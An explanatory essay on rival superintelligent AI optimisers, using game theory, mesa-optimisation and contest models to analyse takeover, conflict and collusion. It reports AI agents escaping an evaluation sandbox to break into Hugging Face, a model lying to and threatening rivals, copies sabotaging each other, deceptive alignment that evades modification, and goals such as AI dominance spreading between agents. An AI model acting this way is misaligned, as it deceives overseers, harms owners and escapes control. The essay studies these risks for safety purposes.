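# Rival Superintelligent Optimisers in One Environment: Takeover of Subsystems, Conflict and Cooperation

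## Optimisers, shared environments and the basic ideas of game theory

Rival superintelligent optimisers are AI systems that far exceed human ability, pursue different goals and act in the same environment. Nobody has built such a system, so knowledge of the subject comes from game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), arguments about how very capable systems would behave, and experiments on weaker AI systems. Much of the interest is in what happens when one system takes control of some of another's machines. The two might fight until one controls everything, destroy much of what they are fighting over, or reach a bargain, possibly at the expense of the people around them.

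### Optimisers and what they control

An *optimiser* is a system that steers its surroundings towards outcomes ranked high by some goal, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on optimisation as a physical process, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a small set of target configurations despite perturbations. A team of people building a house fits this definition, because they still finish the house if it rains or the bricks come late. The essay treats the builders and the house together as one closed system, whereas "optimiser" refers only to the builders, which is more useful when two teams are working on the same plot. Neither definition requires feelings. Saying that an AI system "wants" telescopes means only that it acts to bring telescopes about, and continues to do so when circumstances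 change.

A *superintelligence* is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy. An optimiser's *domain* is the machines, data, resources and delegates that it currently controls, where a delegate is any person or program acting on its behalf. A data centre is in an optimiser's domain for as long as it carries out that optimiser's instructions, even if someone else owns it. In a *subsystem takeover*, a second optimiser gains control of part of the first one's domain and uses that part for its own goal.

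Game theory represents an agent's goals as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. An ideally rational agent maximises the expected value of this function, meaning the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a system's utility equals the number of telescopes it gets, it values a certain 50 telescopes the same as an even chance of 100 or none, since 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If its utility were the square root of that number, the certain 50 would have a utility of about 7.1 and the gamble an expected utility of only 5, so the system would prefer the certain 50. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every utility changes none of the system's choices. A utility of 50 for each of two systems therefore does not mean that both gain equally.

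Optimisers with different goals can be rivals without bearing each other any ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made this point in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued that an AI that maximises paperclips does not hate people, but they consist of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive has an opportunity cost, the value of the best use forgone. Similarly, if one AI system builds telescopes and another builds ships, steel used by one is unavailable to the other, however the two regard each other. This rivalry depends on resources being scarce and on goals that more resources always serve better. An optimiser whose goal was ten telescopes and no more would have little use for steel beyond what those ten required, except perhaps as insurance. Overlapping goals can also reduce the rivalry. For example, if telescopes travel by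 sea, an optimiser for telescopes has some use for ships.

### How two optimisers come to share an environment

The most obvious way for rival superintelligences to arise is for different companies to build them. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three large American developers, all released new flagship models within a ten-day period that November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* favours an industry in which many firms succeed over a race with one winner. If the industry stays that way for long enough, several developers could have a superintelligence at about the same time. Even if each system faithfully served its own developer or customers, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, that this does not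 prevent conflict if the people served have diverging interests.

One developer can also produce rivals unintentionally, because software is easy to copy. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the vast cost of training a model over millions of running instances. Two instances of the same model can work towards different ends because each follows its own instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one model, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, soon began sabotaging one another.

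A rival may also arise inside the first system. Heavy optimisation pressure on a component can turn it into an optimiser itself. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* treats this possibility as a danger because the new optimiser's goal may differ from the original optimiser's.

### A network, telescopes and ships

Suppose AI A runs an industrial network of mines, factories, power stations and a data centre. The network yields 100 units of output a year, and A wants all of them spent on telescopes. AI B wants them spent on ships. B has gained control of the data centre, which schedules the work of everything else, while A still holds the mines, factories and power stations. Neither can run the network at full output alone, because B's schedules are useless without A's machines and electricity, and A's machines stand idle much of the time without schedules. A's utility is the number of units spent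 on telescopes, and B's is the number spent on ships.

Suppose the two cannot agree. A cuts the data centre's power for part of the year, B misdirects deliveries, and output falls to 40 units, of which each gets 20. The pair (20, 20), with A's share first, is the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Neither will accept less than 20, so the divisions of the full 100 units that both could accept range from (20, 80) to (80, 20).

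All of those divisions are *Pareto improvements* on the disagreement point, meaning changes that leave at least one party better off and none worse off. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes that allow no further Pareto improvement. An outcome on the frontier is not necessarily fair, since every division of the full 100 units lies on it, even (100, 0).

Bargaining power also depends on the disagreement point. If A built a spare data centre, failure to agree might leave the two with (35, 5), and the acceptable divisions would then run from (35, 65) to (95, 5). A might therefore build the spare even if it never expected to use it, and B has the same kind of reason to stop A from building it.

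### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party would do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is stable in this limited sense, but it need not be good for anyone. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random.

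The standard illustration is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, named after a story of two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other. In the network, A and B might agree to share the output equally while each has a hidden way into the other's machines. Each must decide once whether to raid or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. If only one raids, it ends the year with 70 units and its victim with 10, and the remaining 20 are lost in the damage. If both raid, they are back at the disagreement point.

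| | B holds back | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **A raids** | 70, 10 | 20, 20 |

If B holds back, A gets 70 units by raiding and 50 by holding back. If B raids, A gets 20 by raiding and 10 by holding back. A therefore does better by raiding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Mutual raiding, which gives each 20 units, is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer the 50 each they would get if neither raided. Greater intelligence does not help them, because neither has made a mistake. A change in the game itself, such as repeated play or an enforceable promise, would help.

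Some decision theorists dispute even this when the two players are alike. Their argument, as Hammond and colleagues set it out, is that an opponent sufficiently similar to me will probably choose as I do, so if I cooperate it will too, and I should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and philosophers usually discuss it as evidential decision theory. With the numbers above, let q be the probability that B's choice matches A's. The expected value of holding back is then 50q + 10(1 − q), and that of raiding is 20q + 70(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is greater than two thirds. Critics reply that A's choice does not cause B's, so whatever B is going to do, A gets 10 or 20 units more by raiding. The dispute is unsettled. It matters most for copies of one model, where q could be close to 1, and much less for systems that different companies have built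 by different methods.

### Chicken

In *Chicken*, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Now suppose A and B have no secret access and are arguing openly over next year's budget. Each can insist on 70 units or be ready to give way. If both are ready to give way, they split the output equally. If only one insists, the other gets the remaining 30. If both insist, their demands come to 140 units, the talks collapse, and each gets 20.

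| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A insists** | 70, 30 | 20, 20 |

The only change from the earlier table is that the party that gives way to an aggressor now gets 30, whereas the victim of a raid got 10. Because 30 is more than the 20 it would get from a fight, A's best choice now depends on B's. A does best to insist if B will give way, and to give way if B will insist. There are two equilibria in which neither party randomises, (70, 30) and (30, 70), and each party prefers the one that gives it 70.

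In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If B insists with probability p, A expects 70(1 − p) + 20p from insisting and 50(1 − p) + 30p from giving way, and the two are equal when p is two thirds. When both parties insist two thirds of the time, their demands collide in four cases out of nine, and each expects about 36.7 units, compared with 50 from an even split. Even faultless reasoners can end up fighting because they have no basis for deciding which of them should yield. Hammond and colleagues list multiple solutions among the possible causes of conflict, because parties that pursue different rational ways of dividing a resource make inconsistent demands.

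In Chicken, a player also benefits from showing that it has ruled out giving way. If B is certain that A will insist, B's best reply is to accept 30. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gains nothing by showing that it is resolved to raid, because B was going to raid anyway.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. Agents have the same goal in this strict sense if they win or lose together, as team-mates do. Two runners who both want the one gold medal have opposed goals, even though their desires match. Hammond and colleagues also trained one language model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian practice of pulling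 over to the left. Although both models were trying to clear a path, they failed in 31 of 40 trials when paired in simulation, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

*Conflict* is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but are not wholly opposed. Hammond and colleagues apply the word to any outcome in such a setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, which includes lawsuits and overfished lakes as well as wars. By this definition, the outcome (20, 20) is conflict in both of the games above. If the network yielded 100 units whatever A and B did to each other, this kind of conflict would be impossible, because one party's gain would always be the other's loss. Fighting is wasteful because it reduces the total. A related term is *costly conflict*, an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. The two notions coincide when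 the parties can divide output as finely as they please, because they can then share any unit saved from waste.

*Collusion* is cooperation between AI systems at the expense of a third party, such as customers or overseers. Suppose that people own the network and expect to receive its output, and that A and B settle on (50, 50) and falsify the accounts. For A and B, this is a Pareto improvement on fighting, but the owners lose everything. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems may collude without intent and without breaking any existing law.

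Greater ability probably affects these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They think conflict and collusion may get worse, because these stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. This is an argument, not a finding, and they also give the opposing case, that advanced systems could search a wider range of settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. Such systems could also face harder cooperation problems than the ones they solve, much as adults who can stop children fighting still fight among themselves.

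### Present systems as evidence

At the end of 2026, superintelligence is still in the future, though some developers think it is close. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is overtaking people in one field after another. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI already speeds up the company's own research but cannot yet design and develop its successor without human help. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends held, but also might not. Experiments therefore have to use weaker systems, which are an imperfect guide to how superintelligences would behave. In August 2026, Anthropic described true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy", with agents stumbling when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own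 goals. Two such agents may fight because of clumsiness that a superintelligence would not share. A truce between them may not show that superintelligences would keep the peace either, since it could reflect habits picked up from human writing or the inability of either side to win. Theorems avoid this problem, but they describe ideal agents with fixed utility functions and a known list of options, and it is an open question how closely a superintelligence would resemble one.

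## How a second optimiser gains control of part of a first one's domain

The industrial network example in the previous section began with AI B already in control of AI A's data centre. B could have gained control in several ways. It might have developed inside the data centre as a by-product of A's efforts to improve scheduling. It might have broken in from outside, or won over A's delegates. Some theorists add the stranger possibility that B steers the forecasts A acts on without ever touching A's machines. Only capture from outside has anything like a real precedent, and the systems involved were far weaker than A and B.

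### What counts as a takeover

A second optimiser's gain of control counts as a subsystem takeover only if the first one did not agree to it. This rules out trade, such as A giving B the data centre in return for steel that A values more. In delegation, the data centre keeps working towards A's goal, however many decisions it makes by itself. A malfunction is not a takeover because nothing steers the broken part towards another goal. A failed cooling system may stop half of A's computers, but it will not resist repair. Merging replaces the two optimisers with one that pursues an agreed combination of their goals, so no rival remains to control part of A's domain.

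A practical test of control is whose instructions the data centre would follow if A's and B's conflicted. It might follow A on ordinary days and B on the few days that matter most to B. It would then be partly in both domains, and B's part could well be the more valuable.

Delegates that drift from their instructions are harder to classify. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents traded stocks in a simulation. The agents were told to maximise profit, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards an environmental goal instead. Recent models mostly resisted direct pressure, but they remained susceptible to drift when they continued from the record of a weaker model that had already drifted. Stating the goal more explicitly helped some models but not others. No outsider had captured these agents, so whether such a case is a takeover depends on how the delegate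 responds to correction. A has repaired a malfunction if the delegate goes back to following its instructions when A repeats them. But if the delegate keeps its new goal and works around A's corrections, it has become a second optimiser and taken over whatever it was running for A.

Dependence on a supplier is another hard case. Suppose A buys all its spare parts from B, and its mines would stop within a month without them. Every machine still follows A's orders, so B has taken over nothing. But B has gained much bargaining power, because it can seriously harm A if they disagree. A seller might create such dependence on purpose. If the parts let B direct the mines, the arrangement becomes a takeover. The definition doesn't clearly cover a case where B threatens to stop deliveries and A hands over a factory in response. A agreed, but only because B had made refusing worse. It seems best to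 treat this as bargaining under a threat, since A still made the choice.

### From within: optimisation daemons

Yudkowsky argued in the Arbital essay *Optimization daemons* that an optimiser can produce its own rival. According to LessWrong, the forum where much of the later debate took place, the essay dates from about 2016 and a similar idea goes back to a message Wei Dai wrote in 2003.

The argument starts with an optimiser that tries many versions of a component and keeps those that score best on some target. If the search is powerful enough, it may find a version that itself pursues a goal. Because the optimiser selects versions by their results, that goal only has to lead to high scores under the conditions the search has covered. Later, the component becomes more capable or conditions change, and it pursues its goal in ways that work against the target. To conclude that the component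 takes over, the argument must also assume that the original optimiser fails to correct it in time.

Yudkowsky's example is natural selection, which favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. In one lineage it produced brains that could plan, and at first the goals those brains pursued correlated well with reproduction. Then humans began to create and share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly, and the correlation became unreliable. Some people now choose to have no children. This was a good outcome for humans, but Yudkowsky warned against expecting anything humane to emerge from an AI's optimisation in the same way. He imagined an AI losing control to a component that maximised something that had once correlated with the amount of available computer memory.

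He wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever an AI applies optimisation pressure:

- The pressure is too weak to create a new optimiser, and the designers have reliable grounds for knowing this.
- The search covers only designs too simple to contain an optimiser, such as small neural networks without loops.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating mechanisms outside itself that reason towards goals.
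- Any reasoning systems that the AI creates share all its goals and safety properties, including its shutdown button.

Weak searches and simple components are safe partly because they can do less. An AI that wants capable components therefore has to rely on understanding the problem or on sharing its goals with them. In the second case, A must get its scheduler to share A's goals, just as A's developers had to get A to share theirs.

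*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made this idea more exact. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. A *base optimiser*, normally the learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network during training, may find a network that is itself an optimiser, called a *mesa-optimiser*. Training selects networks by a base objective, but the mesa-optimiser selects its own actions by a mesa-objective that nobody specified directly.

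"Risks from Learned Optimization" also dropped the word "daemon" because of its human associations. The mesa-optimiser is the network itself, not a small agent hidden inside it, so ordinary training is only a loose parallel for subsystem takeover. The parallel is closer if A trains a scheduler for its data centre and the scheduler turns out to have its own goal.

Part of their case that mesa-optimisers could arise is a simple model of where optimisation pays. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose the network will face N situations, each needing a completely different policy. If it can do x bits of optimisation on the spot, and producing a network with that ability uses up f(x) bits of training, the optimisation applied to each situation is

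(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The first term is the remaining training, divided across all N situations. The second is not divided by N, because the network can apply all its optimisation to whichever situation it faces. Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². The best x is then N/2, up to a maximum of 10. With two situations, it is 1, and nearly all the training goes directly into handling them. With twenty, it is 10, and all the training goes into producing a good optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why varied tasks might favour mesa-optimisers and why the researchers suggest narrow tasks as a precaution.

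A mesa-optimiser may have the wrong objective because different objectives often produce the same behaviour in training. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically until they meet a blue door. A more worrying possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which the mesa-optimiser pursues the base objective only to avoid modification. In one example, the base objective is to reach corner A of a grid and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B. The system runs five times, and training can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B at once, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Deceptive alignment requires the mesa-optimiser to have an objective that extends beyond the next modification, to know that training is selecting it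 for a different objective, and to expect the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machine learning had produced no dangerous mesa-optimisers, and the evidence since then is indirect. Training does give AI systems unintended tendencies. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic's Claude lied to and threatened competitors in a simulated business, and stopped after Anthropic removed the training that it blamed for the behaviour. That is a learned habit in a particular setting, well short of a lasting hidden goal. To study agents with goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, had to supply the goals or values through instructions, because current safety-trained models do not generally pursue such goals.

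### From outside: machines, data and delegates

The second optimiser can take control of machines by exploiting flaws in their software. It can also alter the data the first optimiser relies on, or give new goals to the agents that act for the first optimiser.

The nearest precedent for capturing machines dates from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left one another messages through an internal system that OpenAI had not intended for that purpose. Anderson quotes an agent that justified continuing the attack by saying that its peers were doing it. He cautions that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and was using models with reduced refusals. Agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it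 is unclear how far they corrupted one another. Their goal was also modest, as they wanted the answers to their own test. The incident shows that AI agents can take over other people's machines for ends that nobody assigned, but no superintelligence was guarding Hugging Face's systems.

Most of the experimental work concerns delegates. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed early on that malicious instructions can copy themselves from one AI agent to the next, like a computer virus. More recent findings appear to conflict on how hard this is to stop.

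In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied goals and ideas that cause the agents who adopt them to spread them. They placed one agent that had already adopted such a goal in a team of six assigned to write software. The goal of AI dominance over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and some of these agents abandoned their work for it. It did not spread among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless goals, such as protecting whales, spread more widely.

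In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so a goal could survive only in their files. If a meeting passes on the goal with probability p, the goal spreads exponentially when each converted agent meets more than 1/p others. A goal stored in a file that the agent read as part of its own instructions was passed on at the next meeting 55 per cent of the time, so two meetings per agent would have been enough for exponential spread. Goals in other files were passed on only 17 per cent of the time, and they tended to change as they spread. In some chains the message kept spreading after its content had become milder, which would be of little use to a rival that wanted the delegates to serve its own goal.

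A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for messages that would overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded converted ones to remove the goal from their files. The same search methods failed in a simulated social network, where agents trusted messages less and other posts diluted them. Adding conventional malicious software, however, produced a moderate spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

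Das and colleagues found that one agent can pass a harmful or unwanted goal to another through stored notes. In their tests, the first agent had the goal but lacked the means to act on it. A later agent had the means but no such goal, and inherited only the first agent's notes. A run counted as a success if the first agent recorded the goal and the later one carried it out. Across twenty scenarios and ten fully tested models, this happened in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal and 18 per cent when they described only its values. It never happened without those instructions. Some recorded goals still worked after a hundred sessions of unrelated tasks. An automated search had selected the instructions for producing this behaviour, so the rates show that it is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

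The defences tested helped only in part. In one set of scenario and model combinations, goals passed to the later agent in 71 per cent of runs without a defence. The rate fell to 34 per cent when another AI model checked each note before storage, and to 11 per cent when the agents had no memory tool. Some goals still passed without the tool because many agents wrote them in ordinary files. The checker worked better against openly harmful goals than against notes that looked like ordinary policies or lessons from experience.

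The two studies are compatible. A stranger's request to adopt a goal and pass it on is recognisable enough for a warning to describe. But a note from a trusted predecessor may contain nothing suspicious in itself, and an agent that distrusted all such notes would lose most of the benefit of memory. This suggests that A may be more vulnerable through delegates it already trusts than through messages from B.

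An agent can also influence others without stating the influence in any message. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the first of six agents a hidden bias, for example towards lions. The bias reached the other agents with decreasing strength, although none of the messages analysed mentioned lions. The study used small, older models, and a preference for lions is much less than a goal. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of agents that a few stubborn members can push into a bad collective position. The group stays there after the manipulation stops, because each member conforms to the rest. Each agent behaves well alone, so A would find nothing wrong if it tested such delegates one at a time.

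### Through prediction: the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an optimiser could lose control of its own forecasts. His argument concerns an idealised predictor that uses the *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior. This prior treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the predictor's observations. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As observations arrive, the predictor discards programs whose output contradicts them and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

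Some short programs simulate whole universes. Mark Xu (2020) points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that very few bits may be enough to specify a lawful universe, and that agents with preferences will probably appear in some of these universes. Suppose that agents in one of them work out that a predictor elsewhere uses the Solomonoff prior for important decisions. They could make the part of their universe that the program outputs match the predictor's observations so far. Once these correct predictions had given their program more weight, they could make a false prediction at a moment that matters to them. If A chose factory sites using such forecasts, agents that exist only inside A's hypotheses would influence where it built.

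For this to work, the agents' program must be about as short as the honest one, or shorter. The honest program has to describe A's world and also pick out A's camera within it. Supporters think the agents' program can be short enough, because locating one camera in a universe takes many bits, whereas the agents can use whatever location is easiest to specify. If, for illustration, the honest program needs 500 bits and the agents' program 480, the agents' program has about a million (2²⁰) times the weight. Sceptics answer that the agents have to guess which location the program reads, so most attempts will fail and the advantage may vanish. Nobody knows how to count the bits for real programs.

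Another difficulty is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that agents inside programs therefore cannot use it or simulate anyone who does. One reply was that the agents only need a more efficient way to reach the relevant predictions, and that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

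Another objection is that the predictor may be making no mistake. If it has good grounds to think that it is in a simulation whose makers interfere, it should expect interference. Cole Wyeth once held this view, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he moved partly towards Christiano's, because a predictor using the universal prior does not expect to be running on a computer and so can be wrong about its own situation. One reply to Wyeth noted that nobody had worked out his counterexample formally, and that any real machine would use an approximation to which the argument might not apply. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the Solomonoff prior is not essential to the worry. If he is right, the objection about computation is much weaker, but the argument still depends on a predictor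 taking seriously the possibility that other agents control what it sees. This is by far the most speculative of the routes, and it has no experimental support.

### Whether the first optimiser could prevent a takeover

A superintelligent A would know all these arguments and could prepare accordingly. A 2017 post by Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is titled "Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system". This is plausible because a component that diverts resources to its own goal wastes them, and an optimiser that is good at removing waste should be good at removing such components.

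However, inspection uses resources. Suppose that a thorough inspection of the data centre takes 10 of the network's 100 units a year and always prevents a takeover, and that a takeover would cut A's share from 100 units to 20. A gets 90 units if it inspects and expects 100 − 80r if it does not, where r is the probability of a takeover that year. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only if r exceeds 12.5 per cent. If A could not recover the data centre for ten years, the loss would be ten times as large and the threshold would fall to 1.25 per cent. A rational optimiser would accept some risk of takeover, but only a small one if the loss would last for years. B would look for the parts that A inspects least.

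Thorough inspection may not work either. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a base optimiser might have to be better at finding problems than the mesa-optimiser is at hiding them. Training an inspector that capable could then reproduce the same problem in the inspector. Inspectors that are copies of A may share its blind spots. For much the same reason, Anderson recommends that monitors of AI agents come from a different family of models. He adds that removing rogue groups favours those that are hardest to remove. OpenAI removed its agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later built another.

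A could avoid some of these problems by doing everything itself, but that would be impractical for a large domain. A mine on another continent needs decisions faster than a central system can gather the facts, and a delegate that can handle surprises needs some ability to plan. A can still check some of a delegate's work, because checking a plan is often much easier than making one. For example, it can verify that a schedule meets its constraints without knowing how the scheduler found it. It is harder to verify that no better schedule existed, or that the scheduler will behave the same way next year. Copies of A would make the safest delegates, but even they can come into conflict if given different instructions, as Anthropic found when copies of one model sabotaged one another's work.

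Nobody has a good estimate of how often the new optimiser would be more capable than its host. A reader who raised the question in a note on the Arbital essay reported conflicting intuitions. Humans became more capable than natural selection, but natural selection has no foresight and cannot inspect a brain, so the example is weak evidence about a superintelligent host. A component that develops inside A starts with only the resources that A gives it, and would probably have to hide for a long time before it could resist correction.

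The second optimiser may not need to be more capable overall than the first. Das and colleagues found that weaker models could pass goals to stronger ones. In a scenario about an AI copying itself to an outside machine, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in one of eight runs when it inherited notes from its own model, and in five of eight when the notes came from the much weaker GPT-5 Mini. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that greater ability did not reliably protect a model. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked for a specific action, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. These models were not superintelligent and had not designed their own defences, so the results are only weak evidence against Taylor's suggestion.

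The objection is therefore strongest when the rival grows inside a superintelligence that already has good inspection methods. It is weaker if the superintelligence is still developing those methods while it trains ever more capable components. It is weaker still when the rival comes from outside, because B could be as capable as A before they meet, and A cannot inspect B's preparations. B can concentrate on one weak point while A has to protect its whole domain, although A knows that domain better and can lay traps in it. B might not keep what it captures, since A could cut power to the data centre or try to retake it.

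## Contests for control: one winner or a lasting division

If A retakes the data centre, B can try to capture it again, and this may continue for a long time. Whether one of them ends up in charge depends mainly on how many resources each attempt uses and on whether a small advantage grows into a larger one. Two models from outside AI research make these conditions precise. Both leave out agreements, so they do not explain why rivals would fight when both would be better off with a deal.

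### Secretly retaking one resource

In *FlipIt*, the computer security researchers van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) studied a game in which two players compete for a single resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can take the resource at any moment by making a move, which carries a fixed penalty. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player learns who was in control only by moving, and a player who moves while already in control wastes the move. A player's score is the fraction of time it holds the resource minus its average penalty over time. The researchers had in mind well-funded intruders who stay hidden in a system for months. They quote an official of the US National Security Agency, which assumes that intruders have already compromised parts of its systems.

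Suppose A and B contest the data centre in this way. A move costs A as much as one day's control is worth, and costs B as much as two days' control. Each moves at regular intervals, starting at a random time. Let a and b be the number of moves that A and B make per day, with A moving at least as often as B. B then moves in a fraction b/a of the gaps between A's moves. When it does, it arrives on average halfway through the gap and keeps the data centre for the rest of it. B therefore holds the data centre for a fraction b/(2a) of the time, and the scores are

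A: 1 − b/(2a) − a

B: b/(2a) − 2b.

B's score equals b multiplied by (1/(2a) − 2). If a is less than 1/4, the multiplier is positive and B gains by moving more often. If a is more than 1/4, each move lowers B's score, and B should stop. B can settle at a steady rate slower than A's only if a is exactly 1/4. A gains by moving more often until the extra holding time, b/(2a²), equals the extra cost, 1. When a is 1/4, this requires b to be 1/8.

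In equilibrium, A moves every four days and B every eight. A holds the data centre 75 per cent of the time and nets 0.5 after subtracting the cost of its moves. B holds it 25 per cent of the time and nets zero, because its moves cost as much as it gains. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the player with the higher cost always nets zero when both play periodically. If the costs are equal, each player holds the resource half the time and nets zero.

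B, the weaker side, holds the data centre for a fraction of the time equal to half the ratio of A's cost per move to B's. If A's moves cost a tenth of what B's cost, B would hold it only 5 per cent of the time. As A's cost advantage grows, B's share shrinks gradually, with no sudden drop to zero. The contest is also wasteful. When A's moves cost half as much as B's, the two together spend half of what the data centre is worth, and they would spend all of it if their costs were equal. If they agreed to take turns in the same proportions instead, A would net 75 per cent of the data centre's value and B 25 per cent.

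A can do better than the equilibrium if B knows how often A will move. If A moves slightly more often than once every four days, B loses on average from each attempt and gives up, and A nets almost 0.75. A has to keep moving at this rate even though nobody is attacking, because B would return if A slowed down. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make their own moves take as few resources as possible, for example by running servers as virtual machines that they can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

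Moving at regular intervals works badly against a rival that learns when the last move took place, because the rival can predict the next move and strike just after it. A defender can remove this advantage by moving at random, with the same chance of a move at every moment. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the attacker's best reply is then to move at regular intervals and ignore what it has learned. They leave open the game in which both players adapt to what they learn, which superintelligences would presumably play.

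The game also never eliminates a player. Every move succeeds, and the loser can always try again on the same terms. *Threshold FlipThem* extends the game to several resources and distinguishes a defender who can reset them all at once from one who must reset them one at a time. That difference would matter to A, which might be able to reinstall a whole data centre's software at once but could not do the same for a hundred mines.

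### How decisive an advantage is

In most real contests, the winner of one fight enters the next one stronger. The economist Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when a division of resources can survive this. He used "anarchy" for a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them, and each divides its effort between production and fighting. A book chapter with the same title (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives examples ranging from gang warfare in Chicago to male elephant seals fighting over females. It contrasts anarchy with *amorphy*, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as when fish in the open sea eat what they find and move on.

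Models of this kind use a *contest success function*, a formula that converts the forces of the two sides into their shares of what they are fighting over. If A's force is F_A and B's is F_B, A's share is

F_A^m / (F_A^m + F_B^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in force is. Suppose A has a force of 2 and B a force of 1. If m is 0.5, A's share is √2/(√2 + 1), or about 59 per cent. If m is 2, A's share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent.

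Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if m is low enough and both sides' incomes stay high enough to survive on. A simplified version shows why the limit for m is 1. Suppose A and B contest 100 mines, each of which either side could run alone, and both spend the same fraction of their income on fighting every year. The ratio of their forces then equals the ratio of their holdings, and a ratio of r this year becomes r^m next year. If m is 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 after one year and about 1.4 to 1 after two. If m is 2, a lead of only 1.1 to 1 grows to 1.21 to 1, then to about 1.46 to 1, and reaches 21 to 1 in the fifth year. If m is 1, the lead stays the same, but if one side spent a larger fraction of its income on fighting, its share would grow every year until it had everything.

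A lasting division can still be very uneven. If A puts twice as large a fraction of its income into fighting as B does, and m is below 1, the ratio r of A's holdings to B's settles where r = (2r)^m. This gives r = 2^(m/(1 − m)), which rises steeply as m approaches 1.

| m | A's share with forces of 2 and 1 | Final ratio of holdings if A fights twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 63% | 8 to 1 |
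| 0.9 | 65% | 512 to 1 |
| 2 | 80% | none, because one side takes everything |

This is why survival is a separate condition. Suppose B needs the income of five mines to keep running. If m is 0.75, B ends up with about eleven mines and survives. If m is 0.9, its share falls towards a fifth of one mine, and it stops running once it has fewer than five.

The same formula can also represent A's chance of winning everything in one fight. If the 59 per cent is A's share, B keeps the other 41 per cent, but if it is A's chance of total victory, one side ends up with everything. Low decisiveness therefore preserves a division only if no single fight puts a side's whole domain at stake.

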